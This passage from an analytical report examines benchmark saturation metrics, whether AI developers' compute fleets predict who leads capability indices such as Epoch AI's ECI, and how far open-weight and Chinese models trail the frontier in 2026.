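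1. Reduce the number of questions to an effective number, n_eff = n^α. The default is α = 0.5, which takes the square root.
2. Estimate the standard error of each score as SE(s) = √(s(1−s)/n_eff), and the standard error of the difference as SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).
3. Divide the spread by the noise to get the normalized range, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE_Δ.
4. Convert the result into an index between 0 and 1, S = exp(−R²).

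An index close to 1 means the top five scores are tightly bunched compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values above 0.9 very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything below 0.01 very low.

The formula tests only the first condition because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A high index therefore shows that a test has stopped ranking the leaders, but not whether the cause is saturation or stagnation. LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers keep adding new questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79 percent. Majumdar used the same index and found that the top models had bunched together well short of a perfect score on two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC.

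### Sixty benchmarks

To see how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports from major developers and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring, up-to-date results and regular use, then added others to cover gaps such as languages besides English. The final set had 60 benchmarks, and 23 researchers recorded their properties. On the index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

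Older tests were slightly more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9 percent of tests less than two years old and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent factors when the researchers analyzed all the properties together. Citation counts made no clear difference after they accounted for age. The researchers suspect that scores move closer together because models are tuned for years against the same unchanging test, but their data can't establish the cause.

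The other consistent factor was size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions, so a larger test gets a lower index even if the scores are identical. Using more questions is still sensible because it makes real differences easier to detect.

Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated models after long use. The comparison is imperfect because the crowdsourced tests were older on average. Multilingual tests no longer looked more durable once the researchers accounted for their being 16 months newer on average. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference.

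The most surprising claim is that keeping the questions secret doesn't help, since secrecy should at least stop models from memorizing the answers. Only four of the 60 tests were private, so the study could have missed even a large benefit. (Another version of the paper by Akhtar and colleagues counts eight private tests, so the classification isn't settled.) The slides present the value of private test sets as a myth, which goes further than the data allow.

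### How far the verdict depends on one setting

The exponent α greatly affects the index. For example, if the best model scores 95 percent on a 500-question test and the fifth best scores 92 percent, the index at the default setting is calculated as if the test had about 22 questions.

| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the difference | R | Index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
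| 0 | 1 | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 22 | 7.4 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | high |
| 1 (all questions) | 500 | 1.6 points | 1.93 | 0.02 | low |

The same scores can therefore be rated as very high, high or low saturation. By the usual statistical rule, two scores differ reliably when R is above 1.96, and this test's R is just below that when all 500 questions are counted. The "low" rating understates saturation, since the first and fifth models are still not quite distinguishable. The default setting overstates it, making the models look impossible to distinguish when the case is borderline.

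Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their saturation categories depend on the settings they chose. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3 percent) stayed in the same category. Changing it to 0 left 23.3 percent in place, and using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3 percent. They note that most of the changes were to a neighboring category. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in each case.

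They reduced the sample size because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full numbers the largest tests would almost never count as saturated. The reduction also makes sense for a reason outside sampling theory, which is that faulty answer keys and changes in prompt wording can shift scores by amounts that don't shrink as a test gets longer. But there is no particular reason to use the square root, and that choice makes a very big difference.

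The paper works through five benchmarks in detail, which makes it possible to recalculate their indices with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Spread of the top five, in points | Published index | Index with all questions | R with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
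| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

MATH-500 and LiveBench can't separate the first model from the fifth under either setting. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is rated highly saturated in the published results, but it does separate the two models under the ordinary statistical rule. The finding that nearly half of popular benchmarks are saturated is therefore a rough estimate. Many tests clearly no longer rank the best models, but the method isn't precise enough to support an exact count of 29 out of 60.

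### Is a saturated test a solved problem?

Perhaps nobody should mind when a test saturates. If every leading model can do grade-school arithmetic, a buyer who needs only that can take the cheapest. Akhtar and colleagues themselves accept that when a test is valid and the top models approach its ceiling, the task may really be solved, which is progress. On this view, the leader still has an advantage, but it has no value for that task.

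The objection is strong for tasks that end after one easy step. It is weaker when small error rates add up over a long job, or when a company runs the same task millions of times. In a million attempts, a model that is right 97 percent of the time makes 30,000 mistakes, and one that is right 98.6 percent of the time makes about 14,000.

Some tests that people considered solved were also not solved. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of simple math problems, and corrected the answer to another. On average, faults in the test caused about half of the models' apparent errors on GSM8K and about three quarters on SVAMP, another set of simple math problems.

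The rest were real mistakes, some of them on very easy questions. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink. They took "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee. On average, more capable models made fewer mistakes on these supposedly finished tests.

Two models from the same family allow a rough check on the arithmetic of shrinking gaps. Across the 14 text benchmarks, the published error counts add up to 58 mistakes on 2,752 cleaned questions for Llama 3.1 405B and 108 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Their scores are 97.9 and 96.1 percent, a gap of under two points that most people would ignore, but the difference in log-odds is 0.64. If Meta trained both models on the same amount of text, the larger one used 5.8 times the compute, and the coefficient of 0.79 predicts a difference of 0.60. This is one pair of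 models from one company, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that a substantial lead in compute can persist near the top of the scale even when the scores are almost the same.

### Looking for the lead on harder questions

If an easy test hides a lead, a harder one should reveal it. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that the top five models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, scored within 1.3 points of each other. The same models were spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. But programming and science are different skills, so the wider spread doesn't prove that the coding test was hiding a lead in coding.

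A better experiment would compare easy and hard questions of the same kind. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, does this with older results. The researchers called a question easy if all three of the best models from the previous half-year had answered it correctly. They kept only the easy questions that a newer model also got right, so its score on them was 100 percent. They then tried to predict the model's ability on the remaining, harder questions from the written record of how it solved the easy ones.

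The best method had another AI model compare the records two at a time and judge which came from the more capable model. Its average squared error over 16 newer models was 0.26. Simply assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one gave an error of 1.37. That baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the new model completely. But a saturated score supports no better estimate, since every model in the experiment had the same score.

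The evidence was strongest for coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps and use tools. In math and science, the predictions were better than the baseline on average, but not significantly. In a coding test, the method also worked on six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with their private reasoning hidden.

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked differently from earlier models. Its predictions of their math ability had an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same period. The judge consistently rated the reasoning models too low, so someone relying on this method would have missed one of the largest recent jumps in capability. Harder tests are still the safer way to find a lead, though they take a lot of time and money to build.

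The experiment is still good evidence that models with identical scores on easy questions can differ in ways that matter on hard ones, but it doesn't show that compute caused the differences. A company with fewer chips and a better training method could have the hidden lead just as easily as the biggest spender.

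## Whether the biggest spenders have had the best models

In the first half of 2026, companies with more chips generally had better models. The order among the top few companies, though, depended on the month and the index.

### Five fleets and their best models

Epoch AI estimated how many H100-equivalents each of the five leading American developers was using at the end of December 2025. The table compares those estimates with Epoch AI's ECI scores for each company's leading model of early 2026. Models from that period are the fairest match because their developers probably trained them on roughly these chips.

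| Developer | Fleet, December 2025 (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Leading model by mid-June 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

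The rankings by fleet size and model score match better than the puzzle of autumn 2026 would suggest. The developer with the largest fleet has the highest score, the one with the smallest fleet has the lowest, and only Google and Anthropic are out of order. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five match the fleet ranking at least this closely, so chance alone does not explain the match very well.

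The sizes of the gaps fit much less well. Anthropic scored almost the same as OpenAI with a fleet about two thirds the size, and six points more than Google with a fleet three quarters the size of Google's. Six points is a large gap, because when Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

The fleet figures also differ in quality. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power it used, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bill is close, at 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on OpenAI's memo to investors. It is plausible, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

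For Google and Meta, it is hard to work out how much of the parent company's hardware the AI laboratory can use. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes that 69 percent were in operation, and assigns 46 percent of those to Google DeepMind. It calls its split for Meta "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy.'" Google DeepMind may well have had the largest fleet, in which case the company with the most chips had only the third-best model.

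OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic is also uncertain. The central estimates put OpenAI's fleet at about 1.5 times the size of Anthropic's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90 percent range for that ratio is about 0.9 to 2.3, and there is roughly a one in twelve chance that Anthropic had the larger fleet. "Almost certainly well behind" therefore seems slightly too confident a description of Anthropic, although its much smaller cloud bill also suggests that it had the smaller fleet. The gap probably narrowed during 2025, since Epoch AI's estimates a year earlier were 384,000 for OpenAI and 209,000 for Anthropic, a ratio of 1.8.

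### Spending in 2026

These fleets predate most of the models in the autumn rankings. There are no comparable estimates for late 2026, but spending gives a rough idea of what changed. Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and almost $10 billion for the third quarter, or about $19 billion over nine months. OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for the year would be about $37.5 billion over the same nine months if it spent evenly.

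On those figures, Anthropic spent about half as much as OpenAI over the nine months. In the third quarter, it spent about 80 percent of OpenAI's quarterly average. OpenAI's spending probably also rose during the year, so the actual gap in that quarter was likely wider.

Anthropic also got fewer chips for its money. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on short-term compute commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts.

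It is also unclear whether the spending or the strong models came first. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic scrambling for chips after unexpected demand for two of its products, Claude Code and Cowork. In this case, a good model attracted customers, and the company then sought more compute to serve them. Even a perfect correlation between spending and scores would therefore not prove that the spending produced the scores.

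### Very large training runs

Individual training runs offer a more direct test. If compute determines who leads, an unusually large run should produce a model that is clearly ahead.

Two such models came out in February 2025. Grok 3 was the first known model to pass 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's biggest investment in pretraining up to then. OpenAI's o1 had taken first place on the ECI on December 17, 2024, and it stayed there for 98 days, through both releases.

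GPT-4.5 scored 137, about five points below o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same month, scored 142 with about half of GPT-4.5's compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. That comparison is a little unfair, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length before answering and GPT-4.5 could not. GPT-4.5 scored about eight points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which didn't reason at length either, so the extra pretraining evidently helped. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model, reached the same score as GPT-4.5 in April.

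Grok 4 is the clearest case. xAI released it on July 9, 2025, after the largest known training run, at an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. It scored 147.1 on the ECI, the same as OpenAI's o3, which had been available for twelve weeks. It never led the index, because OpenAI's o3-pro was already ahead. GPT-5 came out four weeks after Grok 4 and scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6×10^25 FLOP, less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the comparison.

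Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training, with 288 billion parameters active on each token, and then postponed it. Meta's next flagship, a year later, was Muse Spark, built with new methods. Behemoth was never ranked, and nobody outside Meta could test it properly, so its case mostly shows that a developer can spend heavily on a training run and decide not to sell the result.

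The two smaller Llama 4 models are easier to compare because the same company released them at the same time. Both use 17 billion parameters on each token. Llama 4 Scout took about 4.1×10^24 FLOP to train and Llama 4 Maverick about 2.2×10^24, but Maverick scored higher, 133.0 to 130.5. Maverick has far more parameters in total and selects from 128 sets of them, called experts, while Scout selects from 16. This design difference apparently mattered more than the nearly twofold difference in compute.

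None of these cases shows that compute is useless. Grok 4 might have scored much lower with a smaller run, and nobody can rerun the experiment to check. The slope estimated by Mertens and colleagues implies that Grok 4's extra compute should have given it an advantage of about 0.7 in log-odds over GPT-5. OpenAI must have made up at least that much in other ways, and the data from Mertens and colleagues suggest that differences of this size between models are common.

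### Did a bigger Claude pay off?

Some people see Claude Mythos as proof that making models much larger is still worthwhile. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it was unusually good at finding security flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that disclosures of software vulnerabilities spiked afterward.

This argument is hard to check because Anthropic hasn't published the model's size or training compute. Epoch AI's model data include compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 but not for Mythos Preview or Claude Fable 5, so any figure for the last two is a guess.

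Prices don't show which company spent the most. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, lower than for version 5.1. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. Companies set prices partly by what customers will pay, so we can't conclude that Astra is the bigger model or that Mythos 5.2 is smaller than 5.1. Estimating compute from benchmark scores would be circular.

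The scores can still show how large the jump was. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give results on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, scored 165 and 162. Mythos Preview was therefore 8 points ahead of GPT-5.4 but only 3 points ahead of GPT-5.5.

The best evidence on general ability comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable, and the earlier versions were probably related in the same way. Fable 5 scored 161.0, 2.7 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which was released 12 days earlier. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a model with that lead can handle tasks about one and a half times as long. Comparing these two models is the closest thing available to a fair test of size, because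 the same company released them so close together. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they differed only in size.

The advantage over the Opus line was also short-lived. By October 23, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 169 and Fable 5.1 had scored 166. In November, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 scored the same on a set of coding tasks, but Opus cost $12.61 per task and Fable cost $15.47. Mythos is therefore consistent with a larger model gaining a few months' head start, but we can't tell from it how much compute that took.

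### Who led, and for how long

The next table lists the models that have led the two best-known general indices since November 2025. The last column gives each model's lead, when it reached first place, over the best model from any other developer. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Index | Leader | First from | How long | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | 23 days | 3.0 |
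| ECI | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | 56 days | 1.3 |
| ECI | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | 28 days | 0.3 |
| ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | 49 days | 2.4 |
| ECI | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 23, 2026 | at least 54 days | 5.0, down to 0.3 by June 9 |
| ECI | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | up to 7 weeks | 2 |
| ECI | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 23, 2026 | until November | tied |
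| ECI | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | – | roughly tied |
| Artificial Analysis | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | – | – |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | by September 3, 2026 | – | 5 |
| Artificial Analysis | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 28, 2026 | about 12 days | – |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9, 2026 | still first in early December | 4 at most |

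The ECI dates up to June come from comparing release dates and scores in Epoch AI's data. The September date comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the November date comes from Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The figure for Fable 5.2's lead on the other index is an upper limit. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives it 65 points, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Neon third with 61, so GPT-6.2 Astra must be between them.

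OpenAI, the largest spender, held first place on the ECI for 187 of the 210 days between November 18 and June 16. It owed some of those days to its Pro models, which use more compute on each answer. The Pro version added 1.0 point to GPT-5.2, 1.7 to GPT-5.4 and 2.7 to GPT-5.5. Without the Pro models, OpenAI would still have led for 173 days, but several of the margins would have been close to zero. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, and in April Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.4 by 0.1.

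Margins that small are weak evidence that one model is better than another, because the uncertainty ranges of successive leaders overlap throughout this period. Epoch AI still counts any increase in score as a change of leader. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day, scored 0.3 points apart with ranges about ten points wide, so it would be more accurate to call them tied.

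The two indices also differ on who was first. 박 (2026), in *구글 '제미나이4 카본', 프런티어 AI 1위…오픈AI·앤트로픽 제쳐*, a Korean news report, describes Gemini 4 Carbon as Google's first top model since Gemini 3.1 Pro eight months earlier. On the ECI, Gemini 3.1 Pro came third, behind GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The indices differed more sharply in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 2, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a day later. The ECI put Astra two points ahead, while Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Fable 5.1 five points ahead.

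This is partly because the two models were good at different things. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the ECI's math benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An index that gives more weight to coding will tend to favor Anthropic. A third index, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but called the model bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

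A model can rank first overall without leading on every test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon came first on four of the index's nine tests. On realistic office projects, it ranked below Meta's Muse Wonder and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, even though Google DeepMind had a larger fleet than either company at the end of 2025. Carbon was open only to selected users at the time, so most customers could not have used it.

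Scores from different months aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index on September 4, adding harder tests and dropping GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 on September 3 to 53 at the end of the month. ECI scores also change because Epoch AI recalculates all of them as new results come in. Astra's rose from 166 in September to 169 in October, although the model hadn't improved.

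### What a fleet 1.5 times as large should be worth

How much of a lead should OpenAI have had? Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a test score. If training compute rises in proportion to the fleet, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic should add

0.79 × log₁₀(1.74/1.19) ≈ 0.13

If Anthropic's model scores 80 percent on a test, OpenAI's should score about 82. The answer changes somewhat with the measure of compute.

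| Measure of OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic | Ratio | Added log-odds | OpenAI's score when Anthropic's is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet, low end of the range | 0.93 | −0.02 | 79.6% |
| Fleet multiplied by the share of spending on research | 1.2 | 0.07 | 81.1% |
| Fleet, central estimate | 1.5 | 0.13 | 82.0% |
| Research compute spending in 2025 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 83.5% |
| Fleet, high end of the range | 2.3 | 0.29 | 84.2% |

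The second row is lower than the third because Anthropic put about 60 percent of its compute spending into research in 2025, while OpenAI put in about half. None of the ratios predicts a lead of more than about four points, and the best guess is around two points.

In the MIT data, a developer's weak and strong models differ by about 1.3 in log-odds, ten times the predicted effect of OpenAI's larger fleet. That difference is enough to raise a score from 80 to 93 percent. If each company releases one model, and quality varies as much as it does in those data, OpenAI has the better model about 57 percent of the time.

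By the same rough method, OpenAI would have the best model 28 percent of the time, Google 26 percent, Anthropic 20 percent, Meta 16 percent and SpaceXAI 10 percent. The company with the largest fleet would be the most likely to lead, but one of the other four would usually be ahead.

The actual record is more lopsided. Meta and SpaceXAI don't appear in the table of leaders, although together they should have come first about a quarter of the time. If the table's eight contests were independent, the chance that neither company would win any of them would be only about 9 percent. The contests aren't independent, since each model builds on the last, and flagship models probably vary less than the whole MIT sample. Even so, some companies probably have an advantage in methods or staff that carries over from one model to the next and isn't reflected in fleet size.

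### Why compute drives progress without fixing the order

OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. By the same slope, that growth would add 0.97 to a score's log-odds, enough to raise it from 80 to 91 percent even without better methods. That gain is about seven times what would be expected from having 1.5 times a rival's fleet.

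Growth in compute can therefore account for much of the progress from year to year but explain little about which company is ahead in a given month. All the leading companies are expanding quickly. Anthropic's fleet of chips grew almost sixfold during 2025, so at that pace it would have reached OpenAI's year-end size in under three months. By then OpenAI would also have more chips, and both companies' models would have improved.

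Release timing can easily hide an advantage that small. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume for a big spender, a company with two thirds of a rival's compute is about seven and a half weeks behind. Epoch AI found that the 17 models that led the ECI between GPT-4 and June 2026 did so for a median of about seven weeks. The trailing company can take first place just by releasing its new model while the leader's next one is still in testing.

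Google's large fleet has not always given it a high ranking. The company probably had one of the two largest fleets at the end of 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Argon, which Google released to selected users on September 30, was the company's first proprietary model above the smaller Flash class in more than seven months. Google's best model just before Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was twelve points behind GPT-6 Astra on the ECI, by the scores that Mantell and Stewart give. Argon narrowed the gap to three points, and four weeks later Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

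## How far behind developers with less compute are

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have such similar amounts of compute that luck and release dates can easily reverse how their models rank. Developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute provide a clearer test of whether scale matters. Most of them are Chinese and many publish their weights, so the evidence comes from Chinese models and open-weight models, two groups that overlap.

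### A tenth of the budget

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI. Both Chinese companies are small, so the ratio for a large company such as Alibaba is probably lower.

The largest data centers differ by a similar factor. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the biggest in China. They used satellite images to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, which limits how much power the chips can draw, and used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2,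 or 5 percent using Epoch AI's higher estimate of 1.5 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

American export controls are a large part of the reason. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers can also rent chips through the cloud or buy smuggled ones, so Huawei's output understates the computing power they have.

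Z.ai's chip shortage may soon ease considerably. Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed source, says Z.ai has filled a one-gigawatt data center with Chinese chips and switched on part of it. If all that power reached the chips, and they did as much computing per watt as Horinger's, the full site would have as much computing power as almost half a million H100s, or about 40 percent of Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025.

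### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI found that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, open-weight models were behind the frontier by an average of four months and an average of 8 points on the ECI. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date when the frontier model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

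That rule counts uncertain cases in followers' favor. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the older frontier model, the average lag is six months. On May 28, for example, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In Epoch AI's later scores, it was at 151.0, above GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore 191 days behind, because it matched the frontier only as it stood before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18.

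Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a gap of about 7 points. It estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The two averages differ partly because some of the best early open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, were not Chinese.

The measured lag depends even more on the choice of test than on the choice of rule. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts K3 about a month and a half behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The ECI lag was based on a preliminary score of 155.5. Epoch AI later raised the score to 157.3, which doesn't change the lag because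 the new score is still between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 was very good at these. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Public tests probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may train harder for the public tests. All these lags also leave out models that the leaders haven't released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company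 announced it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most recent comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

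| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and by December 3 the model was 93 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had been available as a paid service since October 23, so for customers who didn't need the weights, the lag was only 52 days at first.

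On December 3, Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Owning a huge number of chips didn't put Amazon ahead of Moonshot, although other companies use many of those chips.

According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included substantially more reinforcement learning. Moonshot could therefore catch up considerably without paying for another full pretraining run.

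If Kimi K3.1 Pro trails in cybersecurity, the lag is partly deliberate, because Moonshot also left material on cyberattacks out of the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above Kimi K3's 33 percent. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much worse. A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so it has to remove a dangerous skill before release.

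Open-weight models were already six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to an October 16 estimate by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, at 160. Mantell and Stewart note that this is between the scores of GPT-5.4, from March, and two closed models from April. The frontier had since reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the lag is approximate.

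AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests on the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. On narrow tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, an American government testing center, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

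### Converting points into months

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* gives a figure that makes the contest look almost over. In March 2026, the top American model led the top Chinese one by just 2.7 percent. That is compatible with a lag of several months, because the time a follower needs to make up a gap depends on how fast the frontier has been moving:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points the frontier gains per year

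According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The trend for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. The next table shows how much difference that makes.

| Gap in ECI points | As a share of a score of 150 | Lag at 6 points a year | Lag at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0% | 6.0 months | 2.6 months |
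| 4 | 2.7% | 8.0 months | 3.4 months |
| 7 | 4.7% | 14.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 8 | 5.3% | 16.0 months | 6.9 months |
| 10 | 6.7% | 20.0 months | 8.6 months |

A model that trails by less than 5 percent can therefore be half a year behind. The same is true of chess-style ratings, which some websites calculate from people's votes on which of two answers is better. If the top rating is about 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer the stronger model only about 56 percent of the time. But if the top rating rises by 80 points a year, the weaker model is six months behind.

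Percentages are a poor way to compare ECI scores, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. In mid-March 2026, the best American model on the ECI, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.6 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2, a lead of 7 percent. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the lead would have been about 22 percent. The lag would have been a little over seven months either way, because OpenAI had passed Kimi K2.5's score with GPT-5 in August 2025.

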